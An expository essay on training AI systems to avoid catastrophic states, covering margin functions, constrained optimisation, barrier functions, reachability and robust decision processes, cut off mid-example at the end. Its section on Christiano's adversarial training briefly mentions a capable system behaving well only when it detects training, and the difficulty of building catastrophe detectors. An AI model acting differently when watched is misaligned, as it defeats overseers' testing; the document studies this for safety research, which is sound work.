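# Training AI systems to keep their distance from catastrophe, compared with checking them afterwards

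## Background: unsafe states, margins and where safety enters

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train AI systems that act, such as driving controllers and shopping assistants. The system tries actions, a scoring rule gives each result a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more common. Some failures are much worse than poor performance. For example, a car can hit a pedestrian, or a software agent can delete the only copy of a company's records. One family of methods addresses these failures during training by making distance from failure part of what the system learns to maximise. The alternative is to train only for performance and then check the finished system with tests, forecasts or mathematical proofs.

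Control engineers have long worked on keeping machines away from dangerous states, mostly where they could specify those states. Language agents (language models that act through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment system) are a newer and messier case.

### States, actions and margins

A state is a description of the world at one moment, and an action is what the system does next. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the standard aim as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. "Expected" means averaged over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and much of the trouble with rare disasters comes from that averaging.

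*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a physical and a digital simulation in the same terms. In the first, a language model steers a car past obstacles. The state is the car's position and heading, and the action is the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about steering. In the second, a language model manages a shopping cart with a budget of $50. It reads a text version of the shop's page and can change the cart's contents before checkout.

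Each case has a failure set, the catastrophic states that the system must never enter. Each also has a margin function g, which measures how far each state s is from the failure set and is negative inside it, so the failure set is {s : g(s) < 0}. For the car, g is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For the cart, it is the budget minus the cart total, so a $42 cart has a margin of 8 and a $61 cart a margin of −11. Both margins measure what happens in the world, so whether an instruction such as "remove the lamp" is safe depends on what else is in the cart.

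People choose the failure set, and if they choose badly, a system that always stays out of it can still do harm. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on assisted motor racing, a car enters the failure set when it leaves the track or touches another vehicle. The paper compares the conditions under which a robot must operate safely to a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers.

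Rewards and margins also combine differently over time. Rewards add up, so a good step can make up for a bad one, whereas only the smallest margin counts. A car that passes through margins of 3, 2, −0.1 and 4 metres has crashed, even though its average margin is about 2.2 metres. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. An agent trained without protection settled at a reasonable reward but kept committing safety violations throughout training.

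A positive margin does not guarantee that failure can still be avoided. A car moving at 1.5 metres per second that can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If it is half a metre from a wall, in a lane too narrow to turn in, its margin is still positive but it will certainly crash. The same problem arises with the cart. Pandya and colleagues let the agent remove at most five items and judge the total at checkout, so a cart of twelve $10 items is bound to fail from the start because its total cannot go below $70. In one of their runs, a model removed items without considering what would remain and reached checkout with the larger ones still in the cart.

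*Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that staying out of the failure set at each step is not enough, because some states that have not yet failed lead to failure whatever the system does. Designers therefore need a safe set, which Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) define in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* as a set of permitted states in which, from every starting point, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside the set. Safe sets are hard to find. Tools for finding them include the safety value, which is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as it can, and the barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the set's edge.

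### Three places for safety

Suppose the shopping assistant must not overspend. Its developers can change the training objective so that a cart that is over budget, or on course to be, lowers the policy's score during training. They can instead leave the objective alone and run a post hoc check, for example by giving the finished assistant a few hundred carts and counting those that end above $50. Or they can put a runtime filter between the assistant and the shop that blocks purchases that would exceed the budget and removes something from the cart instead.

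Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, makes much the same distinctions. It treats building a system to a specification and verifying that the system meets it as separate steps, and covers monitoring and intervention during use in a separate chapter. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring so that no single failure is decisive.

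Still, of the three, only the training objective changes the policy. A check gives developers information, and its value depends on what they do with a bad result. A filter must judge each action correctly just before it is taken and have a safe alternative available. Pandya and colleagues note that a guardrail that merely refuses to steer can cause an accident when the car is already speeding towards an obstacle.

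In practice, training, filtering and testing overlap. Pandya and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train their filter on the margin function, but leave the agent itself unchanged. In the experiments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a filter is active during training, so the learner never carries out actions it rules out. A developer who retrains a model on the failures found by a test makes that test part of training. Interpreting any result in this field therefore requires knowing which component learned from the margin, and when.

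### Learning with catastrophes

Paul Christiano's essay *Learning with catastrophes* (2016, reposted by the AI Alignment Forum in 2019) centres on the loop of testing and retraining. Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to let happen even once, and builds a formal model around that definition.

An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. During training, the developers have an oracle, a judge that can label any transcript as catastrophic or not. They can also invent situations and have the oracle label transcripts of them before the agent has done anything in the world. Once the agent is acting for real, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the whole attempt has failed.

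An algorithm then has two measures, its probability of catastrophe and its total reward if no catastrophe occurs. Keeping them separate matters because a rare catastrophe barely changes the average reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy that is perfect except for one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes loses at most 0.0001 of mean reward. Doing ordinary work slightly faster more than makes up for that loss. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the same concern about current systems, that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare events that do great harm.

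With unlimited calls to the oracle, the problem has a simple solution. Before each real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any run yields a catastrophic transcript, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none does, proceed to the real episode.

For a competent learner this process ends, after at most as many corrections as the time the learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. But the first step is an exponential search. Christiano's practical substitute is a second agent, an adversary, that plays the part of the environment and wins if it provokes a catastrophe. The first agent goes on to a real episode only after the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row. This is a form of adversarial training. It gives up the guarantee and relies on the adversary being at least as likely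 to provoke a catastrophe as the real environment is.

The Alignment Research Center lists reasons why that hope might fail. Users may encounter situations that the adversary never tried, or deliberately search for them with more resources than the developers had. A capable system might also behave well only when it detects that it is in training.

The model also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, called this assumption somewhat strong in a comment on Christiano's essay. If the oracle looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, then for every bad outcome there is an environment that produces it regardless of the agent's choices. The essay's answer is that the oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision, and only on observations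 that one could fairly expect it to handle. As Shah pointed out, the agent then learns to avoid only the catastrophes it could have foreseen. For most purposes this seems the right target, since no training method can do much about events outside the agent's control, such as a meteorite strike.

Choosing the oracle is harder. Christiano wrote that a person may be enough to judge a weak system, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human. He therefore argued that the judge should be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training. The Alignment Research Center uses a similar device, a "catastrophe detector", and says nobody yet knows how to build one that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe but that a useful system would almost never trigger.

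An oracle is easier to design than a margin function because nobody has to write down the failure set in advance, as long as the judge can recognise a failure. That makes oracles attractive for open-ended work. But a yes-or-no label gives the learner less information, because it is the same for a car that cleared a pedestrian by ten metres and one that cleared by ten centimetres. A margin function distinguishes the two, so the learner can learn from a near miss before any collision happens.

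### Two routes

An example with invented numbers shows how the option with the higher average reward can also be the one that risks a rare disaster. An agent has to clear old files from a server. On the fast route, it deletes them immediately and gets a reward of 10, except in the 2% of runs where somebody still needed the files and it gets −100. On the checked route, it first finds out whether anyone needs the files, and it always gets 7.

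The fast route has a mean of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, which is more than 7, so a policy that maximises the mean always takes it. Over 50 independent uses, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

On the numbers alone, the fast route is not a mistake. Fifty fast runs with exactly one catastrophe still total 390, compared with 350 for fifty checked runs. The fast route falls behind only if there are two or more catastrophes, and the chance of that is about 26%. If the 100 lost in a catastrophe is money that other runs can earn back, the gamble is sensible. The case for caution depends on the loss being something that no number of good runs can make up for, such as the only copy of a company's records.

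A developer who believes that can raise the penalty. Once it exceeds 140, the checked route has the better mean. But the choice then depends on figures that developers seldom know well. With the penalty still at 100, for example, the ranking reverses at a failure rate of about 2.7%, not far from the assumed 2%. The developer can also compare the routes by a measure other than the mean, such as CVaR (the average over the worst given fraction of cases) or, in a robust decision process, the result under the worst of several plausible models of the world.

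The same 2% chance of catastrophe is also a problem for safety methods outside the training objective. A post hoc check of 50 runs would show no catastrophe about 36% of the time. A runtime filter would have to recognise the dangerous deletion as it happens, which requires the fact that the agent skips checking when it takes the fast route. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives language agents this kind of choice in tool-using tasks, and likens that check to an insurance premium because the agent makes it in every run to guard against a rare loss.

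The example is easy in one respect, because somebody has already identified the bad outcome and put a number on how bad it is. Distance to a wall and money left in a budget are easy in the same way. But an agent with a shell and a browser will reach states that nobody listed, and no formula gives the distance between a particular command and a disaster. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own method, which needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome was safe. Many agent domains still lack one. What does training for the margin gain over training for performance and checking afterwards, and how much of that gain carries over to language agents?

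## Theory of barriers, penalties and reachability

Setting a penalty in the two-route example required judging how bad a lost archive is. A constrained decision process instead requires the developer to judge how much unsafe behaviour to allow. The developer counts unsafe behaviour as a cost, separate from the reward, and sets an upper limit on the expected cost, called the cost budget. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the budget.

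### Cost budgets and multipliers

Write J_r for a policy's expected total reward, J_c for its expected total cost and d for the budget. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to solve the problem, which is to look for the policy π and the number λ that settle

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

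The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets the penalty for each unit of the constrained quantity. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is under.

For the two routes, let the cost be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The fast route has a mean reward of 7.8 and an expected cost of 0.02, and the checked route has 7 and 0. The fast route loses its lead once 0.02λ exceeds 0.8, so the multiplier must exceed 40. (That comes on top of the −100 already in the reward, which is why the break-even penalty was 140.)

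Now suppose the budget is 1%. Always taking the fast route exceeds it, while always checking uses none of it. The best policy within the budget takes the fast route at random half the time, for a mean reward of 7.4. It still destroys something in one run out of a hundred, so the chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 runs is about 39%. An expected-cost budget limits how often catastrophes happen but does not forbid them. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, call this the main drawback of the framework, and add that developers usually have to tune the budget or know the environment well to choose it.

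A budget of zero would forbid catastrophes, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But then no policy can be under budget, so the multiplier can never fall. If every useful action carries a little risk, the only policy that satisfies the constraint may be to do nothing.

Training may not leave the developer with the coin-toss policy. When λ is below 40, the best response is always to take the fast route, so the cost is 2% and λ rises. When λ is above 40, the best response is always to check, so the cost is zero and λ falls. A learner that plays the exact best response will therefore swing between these two policies and never settle on the coin toss. Only its average policy over the whole training history comes close.

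Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the standard guarantees for multiplier training cover that average. To use the average, a developer would have to store every policy from training and draw one at random for each deployment, and the policy drawn might violate the constraint badly. In practice, people deploy the last policy, which the guarantees do not cover. In the example, the last policy's failure rate is 0% or 2%, depending on when training stopped.

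Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a quadratic penalty, of strength β, on the amount by which the policy exceeds the budget. With β = 10,000 and the multiplier starting at zero, the best policy takes the fast route 70% of the time and fails in 1.4% of runs. The paper's update rule then raises the multiplier to 20, 30, 35 and so on towards 40. The failure rate falls to 1.2%, 1.1%, 1.05% and so on towards 1%, and the policy no longer jumps. Without the multiplier, the penalty would leave a permanent excess of 40/β. Making β huge to remove that excess would make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning so much steeper in some directions than in others that no single step size suits them all.

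Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within ε of both the best achievable reward and the budget after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², if each round finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier. For problems small enough to store the policy as a table, the total work grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerated error can multiply the work by 64. They prove a similar result for one simple family of parameterised policies, but have only experiments for neural networks. Even where the proof applies, it limits only the average cost, and that limit is useful only to the extent that the cost function measures the harm.

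### The gradient before the first failure

So far we have assumed that J_c is known. A real training run has to estimate it from samples, which can miss a rare failure just as a check after training can. What does each method learn from a batch without a catastrophe?

With a fixed penalty, a policy-gradient method learns nothing about a danger from a batch in which no run ends in catastrophe. It weights each sampled action by what followed it, so a penalty that no run incurred has no effect on the update. If the batch contains a fast route that earns 10 and another route that earns 7, the update makes the fast route more likely. Setting the penalty with a multiplier doesn't fix this, and the penalty also falls, because a batch with no catastrophes is under the allowed limit. Ganai and colleagues describe another algorithm that steps towards higher reward when the constraint holds and towards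 satisfying the constraint when it does not. On this batch it would step towards higher reward.

A logarithmic barrier behaves differently if there is a margin m, the room left before the limit. It adds μ·log(m) to the objective, where μ is a small positive number. As m approaches zero, this term falls without bound and its slope, μ/m, grows without bound. Here is the weight each term gives to another metre of distance for a car near a wall.

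| Term | 10 m away | 1 m away | 0.1 m away | After contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for a crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | Penalty applies in full |
| Multiplier on crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Current price applies, then may rise |
| Logarithmic barrier on distance | 0.1μ | μ | 10μ | Undefined |

The barrier pushes the car away from the wall long before a collision, mostly because it uses the margin and less because it is logarithmic. In a batch without failures, a logarithmic barrier on the measured failure rate would not show how to change the policy either, because small changes to the policy would not appear to affect that rate. An ordinary penalty that starts two metres from the wall also pushes the car away early.

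Logarithmic barriers have their own drawbacks. Training must start from a policy that is already inside the limit, and a single step across it leaves the objective undefined. The barrier also keeps the policy below the limit even when the best policy lies exactly on it. In the two-route example with a 1% budget and μ = 0.1, a barrier on the true failure rate gives a policy that takes the fast route 37.5% of the time and fails in 0.75% of runs. Reducing μ moves the failure rate towards 1%. The quadratic penalty approaches the same policy from above the budget, so the barrier's error is preferable when a failure would be a catastrophe.

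A barrier on distance still evaluates each state without accounting for what follows from it. A car parked 8 metres from a wall and a car moving towards the wall at 10 m/s from the same spot get the same push, μ/8. If the moving car cannot turn and can brake at no more than 5 m/s², it will crash, because it needs at least 10 metres to stop.

### The safety value

The moving car needs v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 metres to stop. Its margin is +8, but its safety value is −2, because even with full braking it would have to end up 2 metres past the wall's surface. The parked car has a margin and a safety value of +8. In symbols, the safety value is

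V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over t ≥ 0 of g(s_t),

where g is the margin function and s_t is the state after t steps from s. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set. Control engineers call the method of computing it Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time.

Taking a minimum instead of a sum changes the arithmetic but keeps the feature that makes reinforcement learning possible, a recursion from one step to the next. The smallest margin a system will ever have is either the one it has now or one still to come, so

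V(s) = min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)},

where s′ is the next state. With one-second steps and full braking, the car passes through margins of 8, 0.5 and −2 metres. Working backwards, the values are −2 at the end, min(0.5, −2) = −2 a second earlier, and min(8, −2) = −2 at the start.

If the failure set and the model of the car are right and V is computed exactly, a system that starts with V ≥ 0 and always takes the maximising action never fails. The guarantee also covers disturbances with a known bound, such as wind, if V is computed as if an opponent chose the worst disturbance at each step. Computing V exactly is the hard part. The classical method stores V on a grid of states, and Ganai and colleagues put its practical limit at about six dimensions. A grid with 161 points along each axis has about 26,000 points in two dimensions and 17 trillion in six.

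Unbounded randomness causes a different problem. If every action has some small chance of leading to failure, nearly every state counts as unsafe and V no longer separates good states from bad ones. Ganai and colleagues describe a substitute, the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the failure set. This is useful, but it gives a probability instead of a guarantee about whether failure will happen.

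Developers can build the safety value into training. In reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, one method from the survey, the policy maximises reward subject to staying safe in any state from which it can stay safe, and minimises the worst violation in all other states. Each state has its own multiplier, instead of one multiplier for the overall average, so good behaviour in one run can no longer offset a catastrophe in another.

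### What discounting distorts

A learner that cannot use a grid starts with a guess for V and repeatedly applies the recursion to sampled states. Suppose a network starts with a value of −100 everywhere. The update for the parked car gives min(8, −100) = −100, and every other state also stays at −100. The guess is wrong, but no update will ever change it. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to the update not being a contraction, meaning that it does not bring every pair of different guesses closer together. Any constant below the lowest possible margin solves the equation.

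Discounting repairs this. The version in general use, which Ganai and colleagues credit to Jaime Fisac's group, is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min{g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)},

where Q(s, a) is the safety value after taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends now, which makes the current margin final. With γ = 0.9, the parked car's value goes from −100 to 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.2 after one update, and it keeps rising towards 8. Each sweep over the states shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth.

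Discounting has the drawback of mixing the present margin into the value. For the doomed car, with one-second steps, the true value is −2. The discounted equation gives −1.88 at γ = 0.99, −0.78 at γ = 0.9 and +0.40 at γ = 0.8. So at γ = 0.8 a car that is certain to crash counts as safe. The value also depends on the step length. With ten decisions a second instead of one, γ = 0.9 gives about +2.8, because the same discount is applied ten times as often before the crash. Halving the time step without changing γ therefore changes which states the system treats as safe.

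Akametalu and colleagues had used a slightly different formula with the same kind of error, and showed how to bound that error. Under their formula, states with a value of zero or less are doomed, states above a certain positive threshold are safe, and states in between could be either. In their main test, the controller had to keep a moving point within a box of permitted positions and speeds. The uncertain band reached up to 18% of the largest margin with their lower discount rate, and up to 33% when they doubled the rate.

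Bringing γ close to 1 as training proceeds would address this, but at γ = 0.99 a sweep is only guaranteed to shrink the largest error by 1%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Reachability* that γ controls both stability and accuracy in this equation, so improving one harms the other. Several methods from 2026 try to separate the two.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount each future margin directly, multiplying it by a positive factor that shrinks with time, so its sign never changes. At γ = 0.8 the doomed car's value is the smallest of 8, 0.8 × 0.5 and 0.64 × (−2), which is −1.28. This differs from the undiscounted value of −2, but it is still negative, which correctly marks the car as doomed. They also prove that the update is a contraction.

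Over an unlimited future, every safe state has a value of zero. The parked car's discounted margins, for example, are 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on down towards zero. The function therefore distinguishes safe states from doomed ones but doesn't measure how safe a state is. Akametalu and colleagues had avoided discounting positive margins for a related reason. A finite horizon keeps the values of safe states above zero, though discounting still shrinks them. El-Hajj and colleagues also leave open whether training converges when a neural network replaces the exact function.

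Chen and colleagues do not discount the margins, and they look further ahead. Each update takes the worst margin observed over a random number of steps, 100 on average in their main setting, and only sometimes includes the network's estimate of what comes after. One parameter sets how far ahead the update reaches. Another sets how often it uses that estimate and keeps the update a contraction. The car's crash two seconds later then enters its value directly, instead of propagating back one update at a time.

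Their method evaluates a given policy, so a bad value means that this policy will fail, though a better policy might not. The method also needs data that include failures, which Chen and colleagues obtained by pushing simulated humanoid robots towards a fall at the start of each episode. For testing, they assumed that a robot still upright at the end of an episode would stay upright, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

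Another option is to limit the problem to a finite number of steps. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) does this and propagates the exact value backwards from the last step. The method therefore doesn't need a discount factor, but its result covers only that many steps.

Rao and colleagues instead use the discounted safety equation to build a single value function for both reward and safety. At each step, the policy's safety value sets a cap on how much of its expected future reward counts. Dangerous states have a low cap, so no amount of later reward can make them attractive. They prove that training converges to the policy with the most reward among those that never leave the safe set.

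The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that training has already come close to a safe solution. It also requires the developer to multiply the margin by at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ), where R is the largest reward in one step and δ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy has anywhere in the safe set. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the factor is 1,010, and it grows without limit as δ shrinks. The paper says that such scaling can make training numerically unstable, that in practice developers set the factor as high as they can by trial, and that the strict guarantee does not hold with neural networks.

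### Barrier functions

Computing the safety value means finding the best possible behaviour from every state. A barrier function h demands less. It is positive inside some safe set, which need not be the largest one, zero on the edge and negative outside, and it has to satisfy a condition on single steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(current state), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

If h is at least zero now, the right-hand side is too, so h is at least zero at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. After t steps, h is at least (1 − η)^t times its starting value, so the system can keep approaching the edge but cannot cross it.

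*Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) gives the continuous-time form and explains why it lets h decrease. If h could never decrease, the system could move only towards greater safety, which would interfere with most tasks.

η sets how early a system must start acting cautiously. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, d − v²/10. At 20 metres and 10 metres per second, h is 10. If the car holds its speed for one second, h drops to zero. η = 1 allows this, but the car must then brake as hard as it can. With η = 0.5, h may drop only to 5 in that second, so the car must start braking now at about 2.2 m/s². With η = 0.1, it must brake at about 4.4 m/s², close to its maximum of 5.

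A valid barrier function needs at least one permitted action in every state of its safe set. A function can be positive in the right places and still lack this property. For example, if h is the distance to the wall, the car is at 8 metres and η = 1 (the loosest setting), full braking satisfies the condition for one second but leaves the car at half a metre, still moving at 5 metres per second. No action satisfies the condition for the next second. Much of the difficulty of the subject is finding functions that always leave a permitted action. The exact safety value always does, because the best action never lowers V.

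The condition can be used as a runtime filter, which replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the condition. It can also be used in training, where the shortfall, max{0, (1 − η)h(s) − h(s′)}, becomes a penalty that depends on how fast the system is using up its margin. With η = 0.5, a car that held its speed from 20 metres would have a shortfall of 5 while it was still 10 metres from the wall. Adding this penalty to the loss does not by itself enforce the condition. If the reward for speed is large enough, the policy may still incur the penalty, just as it took the fast route despite the risk.

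The barrier condition guarantees that a system starting in the safe set stays there forever. This guarantee requires a safe set that contains no failures, a correct prediction of the next state, and an action that satisfies the condition at every step.

Noise weakens the conclusion. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the expected next value of h be at least (1 − η) times the present one, and derive an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. Suppose h starts at 1, η = 0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 per step and never pushes h more than 0.1 below its expected value. The bound is then about 9% over 100 steps and nearly 100% over 1,000. A bound near 100% guarantees nothing, though the system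 may be much safer than the theorem can show.

### Learning the barrier from examples

Engineers can write down h for a braking car, but they usually have to learn it for a walking robot or anything that works from camera images. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) describe the common approach, which is to train a network on samples of safe and unsafe states. One loss term averages max{0, −h(s)} over the safe samples, which penalizes negative values of h. Another averages max{0, h(s)} over the unsafe samples, which penalizes positive values. A third term penalizes violations of the barrier condition between successive states.

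A function that is zero everywhere makes all of these terms zero. Dai and colleagues report that training with the barrier term produces an h that is close to zero over much of the state space, though not exactly zero everywhere, which makes safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart. They therefore build a distance into the losses, so that h must be clearly positive for safe states well inside the limits and clearly negative for states far outside them. They also start from a cautious barrier function that an engineer wrote by hand, and train the network to learn only a correction to it.

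Labels are a weak point. At 8 metres from the wall, the car can no longer stop in time, but a data collector may label it safe because it has not hit anything yet. The loss on safe samples then raises h in a state where it should be negative, and only the barrier term pushes it down. To label the state correctly, someone has to learn the outcome by waiting for the crash or simulating it. For an agent that deletes files, the wait could be months.

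Even with correct labels, training enforces the condition only at the states in the sample. Chen and colleagues note that the guarantee must cover every state in a continuous space, so a learned barrier function needs separate verification before anyone can rely on it. The proof that the system stays in the safe set requires the condition to hold at every step, so a single failure invalidates it. If the condition fails at random in one step out of 10,000, a run of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one failure. The failures also need not be random. Training pushes a policy toward reward, so if h is too high in some region where reward is plentiful, the policy will tend to go there.

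The model of the world can also be wrong. Guerrier and colleagues list dependence on an accurate model among the main limitations of barrier functions. Kaypak and colleagues learn the model and the barrier function h together from the system's own experience, so their controller checks the barrier condition against predicted next states. The theorem requires the condition to hold for the real next states, so an error in the model can hide an error in h.

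All these guarantees assume that the state contains what determines safety and that the system can observe it. Rao and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which needs continuous, well-defined margins and full observation of the state. They say such margins are often hard to specify in unstructured environments. The agent clearing old files has neither. A folder somebody still needs can look exactly like one nobody needs, so any h computed from what the agent sees gives both folders the same value, and changing η or γ can't separate them.

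## Theory of worst cases and tail risk

Even when an agent cannot tell needed folders from unneeded ones, a developer can estimate how often it deletes a needed one. The two-route example put this rate at 2%. Suppose that figure comes from a log of 100 deletions, two of which went wrong. If the true rate were 5%, there would be two or fewer failures in 100 deletions about 12% of the time, so 5% remains quite possible. The checked route has the higher mean reward once the rate exceeds about 2.7%. At 5%, the fast route's mean reward falls to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, compared with 7 for the checked route.

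To guard against a wrong model, the developer could train against the worst rate that fits the evidence, which leads to robust decision processes. To guard against bad luck, the developer could keep the 2% rate and give bad outcomes more weight than the mean does, which leads to risk measures. The two approaches share most of their mathematics.

### The worst plausible model

A robust decision process starts from an uncertainty set, which contains every model of the world that the developer considers plausible. It judges each policy by the worst of them. Its value equation is

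V(s) = max over actions a, of min over plausible P, of E[r + γV(s′)].

Here P gives the probabilities of the next state s′ after action a in state s, E is the average under those probabilities, and r is the reward for the step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. One can picture an opponent who sees the action and then picks the most harmful probabilities.

Each route in the example lasts one step, so there is no later value to add. If the uncertainty set contains every failure rate from 0 to 5%, the opponent picks 5% for the fast route and cannot affect the checked route. The fast route is then worth 4.5 and the checked route 7, so the robust policy takes the checked route.

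*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that applying the equation repeatedly brings any first guess for V closer to the solution, because each pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value. Developers usually build the set by estimating the probabilities from data and including everything within a chosen distance of the estimate. If the resulting set contains the true model 95% of the time, the policy's true mean return will match or exceed the computed worst case at least 95% of the time. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the mean, so a robust policy can still take a gamble if its worst plausible average is good.

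### Rectangular uncertainty sets

The value equation takes a separate minimum in every state. This works only if the opponent's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in the others, a property called rectangularity. When this property holds, the opponent has an ordinary decision problem in which it chooses probabilities instead of actions, and standard algorithms can solve it.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient general method. Grand-Clément gives a proof that can be pictured with towns and roads. A traveller earns a reward only in the home town, and an opponent sets the probabilities of taking each road to keep the traveller away. A joint constraint requires the probabilities of arriving in each town to add up to one, just as the probabilities of leaving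 it do. If the roads allow it, the opponent does the most damage by sending the traveller through every other town exactly once before returning home. Finding the worst case therefore determines whether such a tour exists, which is a known NP-hard problem.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable by giving the opponent more freedom than the evidence supports. Suppose the agent has to clear two servers, and the developer knows that one has a 5% failure rate and the other is perfectly safe, but not which is which. Taking the fast route on both earns 20 − 110 × 0.05 = 14.5 on average, slightly more than the 14 earned by checking both. A rectangular set cannot include the constraint that only one server is bad. It allows both to be bad, which lowers the average for the fast route to 9, so the robust policy checks both.

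The standard theory can also ignore the value of learning. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent does not know which. After each attempt it returns to the start. The agent can pick at random once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. With a reward of 1 for each visit to the good state and γ = 0.9, this guarantees a return of about 4.29. But when the opponent chooses a model for all the actions in a state together, the theory requires the set of models to be convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. One such mixture sends both actions to the good state half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and the guaranteed return falls to 2.37.

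*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) criticizes treating uncertainty as an opponent that always picks the worst case. A drone flies in uncertain wind, but the wind does not depend on the drone's controller, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative. The paper also shows that worst-case planning can fail to distinguish a better policy from a worse one. In its two-state example, one action reaches the rewarding state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The second action is better for every positive ξ, but at ξ = 0 neither action ever succeeds, so every policy has the same worst case and scores equally under the robust objective.

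Shah's objection to Christiano's oracle described the same problem. A developer who keeps adding disasters to the set may end up with an objective that no longer distinguishes careful agents from careless ones. Abate and colleagues propose breaking ties among the policies with the best worst case by selecting one that no other policy does at least as well as under every plausible model and better than under at least one. This selects the second action in their example, but because it only breaks ties, it would not select the fast route on the two servers.

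Another model, called "lightning does not strike twice", lets the opponent depart from the estimated probabilities at most k times in a run. If the estimate is that both servers are safe and k = 1, the opponent can make only one of them bad, and the fast route stays at 14.5. Grand-Clément shows that this problem becomes solvable if the state includes the number of departures so far. But the agent must then know when a departure has happened. An agent that deletes a folder sees at most the result, and it can tell little from one result about whether the rate was 0 or 5%.

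### Cost budgets under uncertainty

The behavior a cost budget allows also depends on the model. With a 1% budget and a 2% failure rate on the fast route, the policy could take that route half the time. If the budget has to hold even when the failure rate is 5%, the policy can take it only one time in five.

Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, explains that constraints rule out ordinary dynamic programming, which solves the unconstrained problem recursively, state by state. Varagapriya instead formulates the whole problem as one large optimisation in which some unknowns are multiplied together. Such problems are non-convex, so a search can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

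Lagrangian training, which adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ, relies on strong duality. This means that the highest value any policy can achieve on the weighted objective, minimized over λ, must equal the highest reward any policy can earn while meeting the constraint. Strong duality holds in ordinary constrained problems under mild conditions, but Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that it can fail when the model of the environment is uncertain.

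Their counterexample has two states. In state A the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. From state B it always returns to A. The agent earns 1 for each step in A, and the constraint requires it to spend a discounted time of at least 0.1 in B, where the discount factor γ is 0.5.

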